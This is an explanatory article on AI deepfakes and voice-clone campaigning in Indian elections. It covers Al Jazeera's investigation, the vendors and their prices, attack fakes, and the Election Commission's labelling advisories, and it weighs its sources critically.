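# Al Jazeera's "Deepfake democracy" investigation of AI in India's 2024 election

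## What did Al Jazeera report about AI in India's election?

Al Jazeera, a news network based in Qatar, published its "Deepfake democracy" investigation in early 2024, before India's general election of April to June. It reported that Indian political parties had adopted AI-generated campaign messages. A political consultant, speaking anonymously, told the network that no party saw anything wrong with using AI to manipulate voters. This account is based on published summaries, not Al Jazeera's original article. The main summary, *Deepfakes Become Politics as Usual*, appeared before voting began in The Batch, the newsletter of the online-education company DeepLearning.AI.

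### The 2024 election

Indian voters elect the 543 members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament, one from each constituency. India had 968.8 million registered voters, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Elections* (2024), the press note that announced the vote on 16 March. That is about 1.8 million voters per seat. Polling ran in seven phases from 19 April to 1 June, with the count on 4 June. News On AIR's *EC Releases Comprehensive Data on 2024 Lok Sabha Elections* (2024) gives a final tally of 646.4 million votes.

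No candidate can meet everyone in a constituency of 1.8 million people. In *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections*, Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon (2024) describe the size of constituencies as a tremendous and expensive challenge for candidates. In most states, a candidate may spend up to 9.5 million rupees (about $113,000), while parties have no spending limit. Parties had tried technical solutions before, such as Narendra Modi's appearances at rallies as a hologram in 2014.

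Modi's Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), a Hindu nationalist party, had governed since 2014 and was seeking a third term. Its main national rival was the Indian National Congress. State parties also matter a great deal, including the BRS in Telangana and the rival DMK and AIADMK in Tamil Nadu. The BJP won 240 seats and Congress won 99. The BJP fell short of the 272 seats needed for a majority but stayed in office with its allies.

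Much of the campaign ran through WhatsApp, which has its largest market in India. Reuters Institute's *AI deepfakes, bad laws* gives the app 400 million Indian users, while the BBC's *Lok Sabha 2024* (2024) gives it more than half a billion. The BJP alone operated at least 5 million WhatsApp groups, according to a Rest of World investigation summarised by Tech Policy Press (2024). Audio and video pass easily between groups, and Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation WITNESS told the Reuters Institute that users of such apps struggle to find any context for what they receive.

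The Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, polices campaigning through the Model Code of Conduct, its rules for parties and candidates. The code took effect when the election was announced on 16 March, and Vardhan (2024) explains in *Election Commission's model code* that it stayed in force until the results. It applies to what parties and candidates post on social media. The Commission also required parties to get political advertisements, explicitly including voice messages sent by phone, approved in advance by a local committee. Under this rule, a recorded call in a candidate's cloned voice needed approval like any other. Enforcement is weak, however, because the code has no legal force of its own, and Vardhan considers any punishment based on it vulnerable in court.

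### Deepfakes, cheapfakes and voice clones

Synthetic media means video, audio or images made or altered with AI, whether or not they are meant to deceive. A deepfake is synthetic media that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Just before voting began, for example, clips circulated in which the film stars Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh seemed to criticise Modi's government. In *The Problem With Wrongly Labelling Real Or Edited Videos As 'Deepfakes'*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chowdhury (2024) reports evidence of AI voice cloning in both.

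A cheapfake misleads by ordinary means, such as a cut clip or a false caption. The campaign's best-known cheapfake was a video in which the home minister, Amit Shah, appeared to promise an end to reservations, India's quotas for disadvantaged castes and tribes. Someone had made it without AI by splicing together parts of a real speech about reservations for Muslims in Telangana, though BJP leaders and several news outlets called it a deepfake.

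In another clip that Chowdhury describes, the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi seems to announce his resignation from the party. The video was real footage of Gandhi filing nomination papers, but the words came from a voice clone, a model trained on recordings of a person that can speak new text in that person's voice.

These definitions do not depend on consent, so a candidate who hires a firm to clone their own voice and greet voters by name is putting out deepfakes, just as a forger is. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of how people used generative AI in political communication, found that a number of Indian candidates had authorised AI portrayals of themselves. Writers also define "deepfake" differently, so their counts may not be comparable. Dhanuraj and colleagues, for example, apply the term to any image, video or audio made or edited with AI, even of people who do not exist.

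### The Manoj Tiwari videos of 2020

Deepfakes had been used in an Indian election campaign four years before the general election. On 7 February 2020, the day before Delhi voted for its legislative assembly, two 44-second videos of Manoj Tiwari, the BJP's president in the city, spread on WhatsApp. Tiwari had recorded neither video. In one, he appeared to attack Delhi's chief minister, Arvind Kejriwal, in Haryanvi, a Hindi dialect that many of the city's migrant workers speak. The other had the same message in English. VICE's *We've Just Seen the First Use of Deepfakes in an Indian Election Campaign* (2020) broke the story.

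The Ideaz Factory, a political communications firm, told VICE that it had trained a "lip-sync" algorithm on Tiwari's speeches until the software could turn sounds into basic mouth shapes. A dubbing artist then read the script in Haryanvi while imitating Tiwari, and the firm altered the lips in existing footage to match. Sagar Vishnoi, the firm's chief strategist, admitted that its tools were not yet good enough to generate a voice. By the campaigns of late 2023, vendors could generate voices too.

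Accounts differ on how much of the speech was Tiwari's own. According to *And I Approve of This Deepfake*, an earlier item in The Batch, Tiwari recorded the attack on Kejriwal in Hindi and a voice actor translated it. ThePrint's *Why the Manoj Tiwari deepfakes should have India deeply worried* traces the footage to a different video, in which Tiwari supported a new citizenship law. By that account, the BJP gave him a new speech rather than dubbing one he had recorded, though VICE reported that the party had vetted the script. The videos carried no disclaimer. The Logical Indian's *Manoj Tiwari's Fabricated Video Was Not 'Deepfake', But Definitely Fake* rejected the deepfake label, while researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology told VICE they believed the videos were deepfakes but were still waiting for their detection software to confirm it.

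Nearly every retelling repeats the claim that the videos reached about 15 million people through 5,800 WhatsApp groups. The figure came from Neelkant Bakshi, who helped run the Delhi BJP's social media, and it looks unreliable. It would mean about 2,600 people per group, but WhatsApp then allowed only 256. Even if every group was full and nobody belonged to more than one, the groups would have held about 1.5 million people, so the rest of the claimed audience can only be a guess at how many more people saw forwarded copies.

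Bakshi's story also changed within days. He first praised the technology to VICE, saying it had helped the party "scale campaign efforts like never before". A day after publication, he described the videos as a pilot that the party had not used in any actual campaign. By 21 February, he was telling ThePrint that the Delhi BJP was a "victim of this technology" and that someone had used it without the party's consent. When BOOM asked the Election Commission, its spokesperson said she knew of no such issue, as Chowdhury (2020) records in *BJP's Deepfake Videos Create Row; EC Unclear How To Respond*.

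### The investigation's findings

The Batch credits Al Jazeera by name for the general claim that India's parties had embraced AI-generated campaign messages ahead of the parliamentary vote, and for the consultant's remark, "Manipulating voters by AI is not being considered a sin by any party." The consultant added that it was simply part of campaign strategy.

The newsletter's writers credit no source for the rest of the item. They state that AI campaign videos had become common in recent state elections. They mention videos from Tamil Nadu's governing party with the likeness of a leader who died in 2018, and a clip from a state election in which a BRS leader seems to tell people to vote for Congress. They also describe the work of The Indian Deepfaker, a start-up that cloned candidates' voices for several parties. In November 2023 it cloned a state-level Congress leader's voice so that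 the campaign could send voters personalised audio messages. The firm reportedly turned down more than 50 requests to alter video or audio to target political opponents, including some for pornographic material.

Some or all of this may come from Al Jazeera's article, but newsletter digests often combine several reports in one item, and the wording doesn't show which facts came from where. The item also contains at least one error. It says Modi helped pioneer AI campaign videos in 2020, whereas The Batch's own coverage at the time correctly named Tiwari. It is safest to treat the two credited points as Al Jazeera's findings and the others as claims that were circulating when the investigation appeared.

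Al Jazeera Journalism Review's *How AI Synthesised Media Shapes Voter Perception*, published after the election, could also be confused with the investigation. It argues that AI fakes damaged voters' judgement, but it is a separate, later essay and not evidence of what the investigation found.

Other sources support the general claim well. Before the vote, the Reuters Institute also described parties using AI for speeches in several languages, personalised video messages and lifelike videos of dead leaders, and judged these uses "not strictly nefarious in intent". Claims about the more harmful side of the deepfake trade rest on weaker sources.

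The vendor's claim of 50 refusals is much weaker evidence than its account of the jobs it did. It knows who paid for those jobs, what it made and how, and it can produce the files. But a firm that sells cloned voices to politicians gains from seeming respectable, and outsiders can't check a refused request that left no product. The figure also comes with no period, names or total number of inquiries. The firm's founder, Divyendra Singh Jadoun, told FairPlanet that "we refuse to do 50 per cent of the assignments". Both statements would be true if the firm had declined half of about 100 inquiries, but they could equally be two rough impressions.

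If the number is even roughly right, there was demand for fakes aimed at opponents, but the number doesn't measure how many such fakes reached voters. A client turned away by one firm can go to another. Tarunima Prabhakar of Tattle, a project that archives WhatsApp content, told VICE in 2020 that less open companies would take on whatever one firm declined to make.

A campaign consultant hears what parties say in private, and an anonymous one can speak more frankly than a named one, who might lose clients. But anonymity also keeps readers from weighing the remark by checking which parties the consultant had worked for, in which states, and whether they had a grudge or something to sell. The remark was also about "any party", and one person can't vouch for all 2,798 parties that the Election Commission of India had on its register that March.

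It is also unclear what the consultant meant by "manipulating". The word could mean a friendly greeting in a candidate's cloned voice or a forged confession by a rival, and parties may well have felt differently about the two. There is some evidence that attitudes toward the milder use changed. In 2020 a spokesperson for the Aam Aadmi Party, Kejriwal's party, told ThePrint that it had never used deepfake videos and would consider them only if absolutely necessary. In March 2024, with Kejriwal in jail, party workers released two messages from him in a cloned voice. Dhanuraj and colleagues list these among the few cases that carried an AI label.

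## Who made the synthetic campaign material, and how was it used?

Parties rarely dealt directly with deepfake makers. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, the founder of The Indian Deepfaker, says in Index on Censorship's *How artificial intelligence is influencing elections in India* (2024) that PR agencies and political consultants placed the orders. Jadoun in Rajasthan and Senthil Nayagam in Chennai appear in most of the English-language coverage, so much of what outsiders know about the trade comes from interviews with two people who sell deepfakes.

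### The two vendors

Jadoun, a 31-year-old college dropout, had been an official in the Congress party's student wing. According to WIRED's *Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve* (2024), he learned to use free face-swapping software during the Covid lockdowns and posted a clip on Instagram that put the cast of *Breaking Bad* into an Indian soap opera. He then took paid commissions, including wedding greetings from dead parents. Sagar Vishnoi, the strategist behind the Manoj Tiwari videos, noticed his account in 2022, and the two began working together in 2023. By spring 2024, Jadoun's company, Polymath Synthetic Media Solutions, had a team of nine. It worked for the chief minister of Sikkim, a BJP organiser and a young Congress politician who wanted his voice kept on file for holiday greetings.

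Jadoun told Marketplace's *The dark side of AI in India's election* that requests had risen from two or three a year to more than 250. In The New York Times' *How A.I. Tools Could Change India's Elections* (2024), he says he received 200 political requests and accepted 14. WIRED reports 250 messages asking for attacks on opponents, so his counts are best treated as approximate.

Nayagam's firm, Muonium, grew out of Tamil cinema. *From politics to cinema* (Kamble, 2024) describes an early hit in which the firm replaced one actress with another in a film dance. Muonium also cloned the voice of the late playback singer S. P. Balasubrahmanyam, which led to a legal dispute. Nayagam said in *The Era of AI-Generated Election Campaigning is Underway in India* (Shukla, 2024) that bereaved families soon began asking him to recreate their relatives. Both firms were therefore recreating dead people for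 private customers as well as for politicians.

### How they made a personalised message

Jadoun starts with footage of a politician looking straight into a camera and talking. The New York Times reports that he worked from about five minutes of material, but in Harvard Political Review's *Shaping Robust AI Regulation* he said he records 15 to 30 minutes, plus a clip in which the politician consents to the cloning. Software isolates the face in each frame and measures features such as the lips and gaze. One model learns from these measurements to move the mouth realistically, and another learns the cadence and intonation of the voice. Jadoun said he often needed six to eight hours of adjustment before the lips matched the words.

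After that, the work is mostly automatic. The software takes a list of voters and puts each name, and sometimes a neighbourhood, into the script. The cloned voice reads the script, and for a video the face model matches the mouth to the audio. In one demonstration, Jadoun's system made about 20 greetings in four minutes. He said it could make up to 10,000 videos a day, and that he rented extra processors for bigger jobs.

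Personalised messages depend as much on voter data as on the AI clone. BJP workers use an app called SARAL. It showed Shakti Singh Rathore, the party organiser in Ajmer, thousands of local people who had benefited from government schemes, so a message could mention the benefits a voter had received. Rathore told WIRED that the data came "from the party", and the magazine calls the party's right to hold it a grey area.

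Some vendors also offered calls that could respond to what voters said. The system turns the voter's speech into text, a language model drafts a reply, and the cloned voice speaks it. The New York Times describes such calls as a working product, but WIRED's reporters watched a demonstration in which the clone lagged, invented things and got stuck repeating one phrase. Jadoun admitted that in a call to a real voter, the clone had spoken so loudly that it seemed to scream. Most AI calls in the general election were one-way recordings.

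### Prices and the number of calls

Jadoun had delivered five AI campaigns for a total of $55,000 when WIRED profiled him. He charged 125,000 rupees (about $1,500) for a video avatar and 60,000 rupees ($720) for an audio clone, which WIRED says was well below the big consultancies' rates. Laha Roy (2024) collected somewhat higher quotes from agencies for *LS Elections 2024*: 100,000 to 200,000 rupees for an avatar and nearly 100,000 for a voice.

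Making the clone was a one-off cost. Quoted delivery prices varied far more, from a fraction of a cent per person in *Ghost in the machine*, an AFP report published by The Star, to more than ten cents elsewhere.

| Source of the quote | Service | Approximate cost per person or call |
|---|---|---|
| Jadoun, in The Star | WhatsApp delivery to 400,000 people for $1,200 | 0.3 cents |
| iToConnect, a calling firm, in WIRED | One AI call, at an eighth of the cost of a human caller | 0.6 cents |
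| Harvard Political Review | Personalised calls or videos to 10 million people for $59,500 | 0.6 cents |
| Agencies, in Laha Roy | Content and delivery for 400,000 people | 10 to 14 cents |
| Jadoun, in Dhanuraj and colleagues | 500,000 personalised calls and messages for under $60,000 | Up to 12 cents |

Some of the spread in prices comes from comparing delivery alone with full packages. But two of the quotes are for almost the same sum, even though one audience is 20 times larger than the other, and one of those quotes may be a mistake.

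The best-known figure for volume is more than 50 million voice-clone calls in the two months before voting began in April. WIRED got it from an unnamed company that is one of India's largest business messaging operators. Such a company can see a lot of traffic, but it also profits when campaigns think other campaigns are buying calls. The figure counts calls rather than listeners. Even if every call had gone to a different voter, they would have reached about one in 19 of the electorate.

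The firm iToConnect told WIRED it had made 25 million personalised calls in two weeks in Telangana and Andhra Pradesh, after making 20 million for 15 politicians in the 2023 state elections. The earlier calls lasted 30 seconds. Some asked for a vote, and others just wished the voter a happy birthday.

### The Ajmer campaign

Rathore's campaign is the most detailed example on record, and it offers a good way to check the industry's numbers. Dhanuraj and colleagues report that he spent $24,000 on personalised videos and phone calls to reach 1.2 million people, or two cents each. WIRED's account of his filming session with Jadoun mentions 300,000 potential voters around Ajmer.

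The larger number, 1.2 million, comes from The New York Times, which reported it as Rathore's own claim. He was not a candidate, and he said he had spent his own money as an investment in his future with the BJP. His figure is a total for videos and calls together, with no area specified. WIRED's 300,000 is the target audience in one area for a single product, the avatar Jadoun was building. Dhanuraj and colleagues list the target as potential voters in Ajmer, but 1.2 million would be two-thirds of an average constituency.

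The timing also makes it unlikely that 1.2 million people received a personalised video. WIRED places Rathore's first cloning on an April afternoon, and The New York Times published his claim before voting opened on 19 April. At 10,000 videos a day, Jadoun's team could have made fewer than 200,000 by then. Unless it rented much more computing power, most of the contacts must have been phone calls. Rathore also paid for information about who didn't answer, so the total may include calls that nobody picked up, or several calls to the same person. If he reached only 300,000 people, the cost was still low, at eight cents each.

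Sources also disagree about whether Rathore's messages carried a label. Dhanuraj and colleagues mark the case "No AI disclaimer". Jadoun told The New York Times that his videos carried an "A.I. generated" label and that his chatbots announced what they were. The newspaper also found that one recipient, a resort owner named Narendra Singh Bhati, had not realised that the call was AI-generated, although the script made that clear, and had even said goodbye to Rathore at the end. His account suggests that at least the calls included a disclosure. Jadoun conceded to Laha Roy that many people don't know what to make of an "AI generated" tag.

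### The $50 million estimate

Bruce Schneier and Vandinika Shukla write in Schneier on Security's *AI and the Indian Election* that parties spent an estimated $50 million on authorised AI content, but they give no source. Dhanuraj and colleagues repeat the figure, citing Schneier and Shukla. Shukla had already used it in May, also without a source, as a forecast of spending "over $50 million".

Outlook India's *Deepfakes Take Center Stage In India's Elections* credits the $50 million figure to Rest of World, a technology news site. The source appears to be Rest of World's *AI companies are making millions producing election content in India*, published on 30 April 2024. A summary of it says parties were "projected" to spend more than $50 million, whereas Outlook India says "up to" that amount. None of these retellings explains who made the projection or how. In June, Schneier and Shukla reported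 the figure as money spent, with no sign that anyone had totalled the actual spending. *India's Experiments With AI in the 2024 Elections* (Gupta and Mathews, 2024) still described it as a projection in September. WIRED's "$60 million business opportunity" has no stated source either.

A named source, Venugopal Ganganna, who runs the marketing agency Langoor, gave Laha Roy a much lower estimate. He said the election had brought 800 million to 1 billion rupees of AI spending, or about $10 million to $12 million. His total is smaller even though it also covers research into voters' opinions and the planning of advertising.

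The $50 million estimate looks high against the known prices, though they aren't conclusive. Fifty million calls would cost about $300,000 at iToConnect's rate, or $6 million at the 12 cents per call implied by Dhanuraj and colleagues. Larger consultancies charged more than Jadoun and may account for much of the rest, but it would take about 900 businesses with his election income to reach $50 million. The estimate is a mid-campaign forecast of unknown origin, and the real sum could easily be several times smaller. Even $50 million would be 0.3% of the $16 billion that the Center for Media Studies, an Indian non-profit, expected the whole election to cost.

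### AI resurrections

Both of Tamil Nadu's big rival parties used dead leaders, and so did a Congress candidate in the same state.

M. Karunanidhi, a former chief minister who led the DMK, died in 2018. In January 2024 he appeared in deepfake video at the party's youth wing conference and at the launch of a friend's memoir. Harvard Political Review describes an eight-minute speech in which he praises the party and his son, M. K. Stalin, the state's chief minister. Nayagam, who made the deepfake, told Shukla that people in the film industry had commissioned it for the book launch, as a private event, and that it "quickly became viral and political". Schneier and Shukla state that the DMK authorised the conference appearance. Both accounts can be true if the two appearances were separate jobs. Stalin could speak for the family, but the speech also praised him. None of these reports mentions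 a label, though the audience would have known that Karunanidhi was dead.

J. Jayalalithaa of the AIADMK, another former chief minister, died in 2016. In February 2024 her party's official X account posted a minute-long audio clip in which her cloned voice calls the DMK state government "corrupt and useless" and asks listeners to stand by her. Dhanuraj and colleagues say whether several of the cases they list had a disclaimer, but not whether this one did. A separate company, IndiaSpeaks Research Lab, phoned voters in Jayalalithaa's voice to endorse a candidate. WIRED reports that the company had permission from her party but not from her family.

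H. Vasanthakumar was the Congress MP for Kanyakumari, at India's southern tip, until he died of Covid. His son, Vijay Vasanth, was defending the seat. Four days before voting began, Vasanth's team shared a two-minute video it had made for Instagram, in which the father calls his son "the rightful heir" to voters' love and faith. WIRED and Index on Censorship mention no AI label, but the script makes clear that the video is synthetic, because Vasanthakumar describes catching the virus and dying. In this case the family clearly did agree, through the son, who stood to gain votes from the video.

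Jadoun made a similar endorsement for the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, Jagan Mohan Reddy, using a fake of his father, who died in a helicopter crash in 2009. No report mentions any of these dead politicians giving permission before they died. The relatives and party officials who could authorise the fakes were usually the ones who stood to gain from them.

### The argument over authorised deepfakes

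Schneier and Shukla make the best case for the technology, arguing that translating speeches makes politics more accessible, especially to rural and poor voters. India has 22 official languages, and the BJP used an AI tool called Bhashini to translate Modi's Hindi speeches into eight other languages, including Tamil and Bengali. Translation also seems the easiest use to defend, because the politician did give the original speech.

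The calls also appeal to campaigns because they are cheap. Dhanuraj and colleagues suggest that this could help small parties compete with the BJP, which accounted for 55% of the party spending they cite for 2014 to 2023. That may be right for a candidate who already has voters' phone numbers. But the technology could just as well widen the gap, because cheap calls are worth more to a party with a good list, and more than 4 million BJP workers were using SARAL every month.

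Many voters liked the calls. After iToConnect's 2023 campaign, people visited party offices to say how pleased they were that the candidate had phoned and used their name. They didn't know they had been listening to AI. Sam Gregory of WITNESS objected in WIRED that "delightingly deceiving voters doesn't excuse the deception". This example supports his objection, because the voters were grateful for attention that no politician had given them. Vasanth's team went further and made AI video calls designed to look as if he was speaking live.

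The politician's consent doesn't answer this objection, because the voter is the one being misled. Not everyone who was cloned consented, either. WIRED reports that hundreds of thousands of calls endorsed a local candidate in Modi's voice, using a clone trained on speeches available online, and mentions no permission. Clones of dead politicians raise a further problem, because they use the authority of someone who can no longer refuse or change their mind. A voter who trusted Jayalalithaa has no way of knowing whether she would have backed the candidate.

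The vendors tried to set their own limits. Shortly before Rathore's filming session, the start-ups Polymath, Muonium and Dubverse issued an "Ethical AI Coalition Manifesto". It promised to protect data privacy and to ensure that AI was "not used to manipulate elections" (quoted in Majumdar, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th General Elections*). New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections* presents such pledges as an attempt to calm a government that had begun issuing advice on AI. It also reports that Jadoun considered depictions of dead leaders commenting on current candidates to be part of his firm's "ethical" work. In practice, "ethical" seems to have meant that the client had authorised the fake and that it didn't smear anyone.

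The manifesto also covered only three companies, and campaigns may soon not need companies to make their AI material. The JDU, the party of Bihar's chief minister, made its own for its later campaign in the state. BOOM's *Loudspeakers to language models* describes a team of seven or eight video editors and 100 social media workers using a handful of free tools.

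## How were fakes used against rivals, and what did parties and the Election Commission do?

Telangana voted for a new state assembly on 30 November 2023. At 9:30 that morning, a local newspaper reported that the state's Congress party had posted a video on X in which K. T. Rama Rao, a leader of the governing BRS, seemed to ask people to vote for Congress. This appears to be the clip The Batch mentioned.

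Telangana Today's *Desperate Congress resorts to deepfake video on KTR* (2023) also describes the original video, in which Rama Rao explained that Y. S. Sharmila, the founder of a smaller party, had withdrawn from the election and had asked people to support Congress. He may therefore have said something close to the words in the clip while describing Sharmila's appeal. Someone could have made the clip without AI by cutting the part that named her. The newspaper blamed "deepfake software" but cited no test or expert, so the clip could be a deepfake or a cheapfake.

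Telangana Today also had close ties to the BRS. Rama Rao's father, K. Chandrasekhar Rao, led the party and was chief minister at the time. He had set up the paper's publisher in 2010 with D. Damodar Rao and their families, according to ICRA's *Telangana Publications Private Limited* (2024), a credit-rating report. MediaNews4U's *KCR owned Telangana Publications to launch new English daily Telangana Today* (2016) puts his declared investment at just over 40 million rupees. The publisher also relied on state advertising. After the BRS lost power, ICRA cut its credit rating and expected its revenue to fall by 20–25%. The paper therefore had good reason to describe the clip in the way that hurt Congress most. Its claim that Congress posted the video is easier to trust, because it named the official account, which readers could check.

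The BRS complained to the Election Commission on 29 November, the day before the newspaper reported the clip. According to NDTV's *KCR's Party Files Complaint Against Congress Over Leader's "Deepfake" Video* (2023), the party cited unnamed "reliable sources" who said that Congress was making fake audio and video of Rama Rao, his father and other candidates. The party expected the material to spread and asked the Commission to restrain Congress. Telangana Today's *Deepfake campaign* (2023) quotes the same complaint. Neither article links the complaint to a particular clip or mentions any action by the Commission. The complaint warned of fakes that might appear, so it can't confirm how the Rama Rao video was made.

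### Attack videos on WhatsApp

Earlier that month, campaign workers had described a much less visible trade in fakes. Outlook Business' *Deepfake Elections* drew on interviews with almost a dozen people at consultancies that, between them, served all the major parties. One consultant in Telangana admitted releasing a deepfake against an opponent the week before, and also knew what the other side was doing. "But nobody will take it public because everyone's hands are dirty," the consultant said.

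The consultants preferred WhatsApp because users of Instagram, Facebook and X can report a suspicious post. By the time a video reached those platforms and someone took it down, it had passed through hundreds of private groups. Campaigns created some of these groups and bought others from local influencers. In rural areas, control of a group with 250 members cost about 5,000 rupees ($60). One consultant said campaigns sorted groups by how gullible the members seemed and sent the worst material to people aged 18 to 25. This material included doctored images that showed women candidates drinking and portrayed male candidates as womanisers or as disrespectful of their own religion and caste.

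These people were admitting to misconduct, so their accounts are more believable than a vendor's story of refusing it. But they also sold influence for a living, and Outlook Business names none of them. Doctored images also don't require AI. Gutta, writing for the fact-checking site Logically Facts, found many ordinary fakes in the same Telangana campaign, including edited videos, false newspaper reports and forged letters from politicians.

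### The film stars and the Maharashtra recordings

The cloned-voice clips of Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh were fake endorsements of Congress. Deccan Herald's *Remove fake content within 3 hours, EC tells political parties* (2024) reports that the videos were removed and that criminal complaints followed. The newspaper also lists the Amit Shah cheapfake as a deepfake.

A party can benefit from a fake clip without commissioning it. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, notes that a party representative amplified a synthetic video of a Hindi film actor praising Congress. A representative who shares a fake can claim to have believed it was real, and a complaint about its creator doesn't address that claim.

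In Maharashtra, the BJP used its own official account to post what it called leaked conversations about a scam. The recordings implicated several people, including a member of a rival party. The four posts went up within six minutes, starting at 10:58 pm on the night before the state voted in November 2024. BOOM and Logically Facts analysed the audio, and at least three of the clips appear to be AI-generated.

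This is the clearest case of a major party using apparent deepfakes against a rival. The BJP itself posted them, and the people named in them had almost no chance to reply before polls opened. Waghre found no public evidence that the Election Commission acted on the posts. They were still on the BJP's account in January 2026, more than a year later.

### The liar's dividend

Fakes can also help a politician caught on a genuine recording, who can dismiss it as fake because people know that fakes exist. This advantage is called the liar's dividend. Jadoun has said that a client asked him to make a genuine video look fake, which would have created this advantage.

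Such a job would have Jadoun add signs of AI to real footage, whereas he usually hides them. If the doctored copy spread, the politician could point to its flaws, and a fact-checker who tested that copy would find evidence of manipulation. Voters would have to work out that a cleaner version existed and had come first. Jadoun is the only source for this account.

Politicians can try the same defence without a vendor. Waghre reports that the head of the BJP's IT cell, which runs the party's online campaigning, tried to dismiss genuine videos as synthetic. Before Telangana's vote, the BRS warned the Commission to expect fake recordings of its leaders. Whatever the party intended, such a warning could make it easier to deny a real recording.

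People also sometimes mistake real videos for deepfakes. In November 2023, Modi reportedly asked OpenAI to flag deepfakes after seeing a video in which he seemed to perform a garba, a traditional dance. The video was real footage of a lookalike.

Modi was more relaxed about a synthetic dance video in May 2024, calling it a "delight" and praising such creativity at the height of the campaign. Shortly before, police in Kolkata had threatened people who shared a similar video of Mamata Banerjee, the chief minister of West Bengal and an opponent of the BJP. Waghre reads Modi's reply as political one-upmanship. The two reactions gave voters and campaigners little idea of what officials considered harmful.

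### The open letter of February 2024

The first attempt to restrain parties in the general election was an open letter in February 2024, in which 15 organisations and more than 200 individuals asked India's parties to promise publicly not to create deceptive or manipulative synthetic media. The letter had no legal force, so its signatories could only shame a party that broke its promise. According to Waghre, no party made the promise.

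A refusal to sign doesn't prove that a party meant to deceive anyone. Parties may have feared that rivals would quote the pledge back at them, particularly as it is hard to tell a personalised greeting from a manipulative one. But their silence fits the Telangana consultant's remark that everyone had dirty hands.

### The Election Commission's three advisories

By late 2023 the Commission had announced no measures on deepfakes. Its voluntary code with social media companies, agreed for the 2019 election, didn't mention them. S. Y. Quraishi, a former chief election commissioner, told Outlook Business that the Commission should act separately from the IT ministry, because some deepfakes could come from ruling parties and people in power might ignore them.

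The Commission issued its first advisory on 6 May 2024, more than two weeks after voting started. The accompanying press note, the Election Commission of India's *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), told parties not to publish or circulate deepfakes. Parties had to remove such content within three hours of learning about it and warn the person responsible. They also had to report unlawful material and fake accounts to the platforms and take unresolved cases to a government appeals committee.

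These directions to parties created no new offence or penalty. The Commission relied on existing laws against impersonation and misinformation, and on the weakly enforced Model Code of Conduct. The only consequence it specified for the person who posted a fake was a warning from their own party. Waghre also points out that the Commission never defined what counted as notifying a party, so in the Maharashtra case the BJP could argue that its three hours had never begun.

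The Commission could order posts taken down, as it did with X in April 2024. But Waghre found no evidence of action against anti-Muslim campaign videos that the BJP made soon afterwards with conventional animation. The three-hour rule for deepfakes would have done little about those videos, since viewers would not mistake them for real recordings.

The advisory seems to have been a response to the wider problem rather than to Al Jazeera's investigation, which neither the press note nor Waghre mentions. The press note attributes the advisory to violations by parties. Waghre traces it to a petition in the Delhi High Court, where the judges had asked the Commission to consider the petitioners' concerns about deepfakes.

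The Commission issued its second advisory on 16 January 2025, during the campaign for Delhi's assembly. It asked parties to label material that AI had generated or significantly altered as "AI-Generated", "Digitally Enhanced" or "Synthetic Content", and to put disclaimers in advertisements. *Delhi Assembly Elections 2025* (Joy, 2025) says the Commission urged and advised parties to do this, and mentions no penalty. Waghre notes that the advisory didn't refer to any party's past violations, though several, including the Maharashtra posts, were public by then.

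Police in Delhi, by contrast, had opened a case days earlier against the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP) over AI videos of Modi and Shah on its official X account. In one, AAP put BJP leaders' faces on the villains in a Bollywood film scene and replaced the dialogue with talk about the election. BOOM's *ECI Mandates Labels for AI-Generated Campaign Content* records that the BJP filed several complaints and that AAP dismissed the accusations as politically driven.

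AAP's defence is partly convincing. Delhi's police answer to the national home ministry, which Shah headed, and few viewers would have mistaken a film parody for a secret recording. The Maharashtra audio was far more likely to deceive people, yet the Commission took no known action on it. Different bodies handled the two cases, so the contrast doesn't prove coordinated bias, but it suggests that officials didn't decide whether to act based on how likely a fake was to mislead people.

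The third advisory, of 24 October 2025, was much more specific. Storyboard18's *ECI cracks down on Deepfakes, mandates labeling of AI generated election campaign* (2025) sets out the requirements:

- A label must cover at least 10% of the visible area of an image. For audio, the disclosure must come in the first 10% of the running time, and for video the label must sit at the top of the screen.
- The caption or metadata must name whoever generated the content.
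- Parties may not use a person's face, voice or identity without consent in a way that could mislead voters.
- Parties must keep records of their AI material, with its creators and timestamps, for the Commission to inspect.
- The three-hour limit for removal still applies, and the clock now starts when the party detects the content or someone reports it.

The Commission issued this advisory under Article 324 of the Constitution, which gives it control over the conduct of elections. Storyboard18 calls the directions binding, and they have a firmer basis than the earlier advice, but the article mentions no fine or other punishment. The record-keeping rule could still make it harder for a party that followed it to deny where a fake came from, but a party hiding its role would leave the fake out of its records.

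The ban on unauthorised likenesses also doesn't prohibit most of the vendors' work. Candidates who cloned their own voices had consented, so the main new requirement was a label. It is unclear from the reported wording who may consent on behalf of dead politicians.

Parties don't seem to have taken labelling seriously. Waghre describes repeated posts in 2025 from official BJP accounts, especially in Assam and Delhi, that demonised Muslims and Congress leaders. Few, if any, carried the labels the Commission wanted. Other parties used synthetic media against Modi, including a depiction of his late mother criticising him, though Waghre considers their material less divisive.

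The Commission's reputation made enforcement harder. Opposition parties accused it of favouring the BJP in revising the electoral rolls, and Congress alleged that irregularities in the rolls amounted to vote theft. The Commission responded combatively. These allegations meant that any decision to punish or ignore a party's deepfake was likely to look partisan to someone.

### The 2026 changes to the IT Rules

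The Commission's advisories to parties didn't directly put pressure on platforms, but the national government can. Its first attempt, in March 2024, went badly. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology tried to make platforms ask permission before releasing AI tools it considered unreliable, just after a minister had objected to an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot about whether Modi was a fascist.

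The ministry later amended the IT Rules, which platforms must follow to keep their protection from liability for what users post. It published a draft in October 2025, two days before the Commission's third advisory, and issued the final version on 10 February 2026, giving platforms ten days to comply.

According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), the rules now cover "synthetically generated information", meaning artificially made or altered audio and visuals that look authentic and portray people or events as if they were real. Routine editing, such as colour correction, doesn't count, and an obvious cartoon shouldn't either. This definition is close to the meaning of "deepfake" used here.

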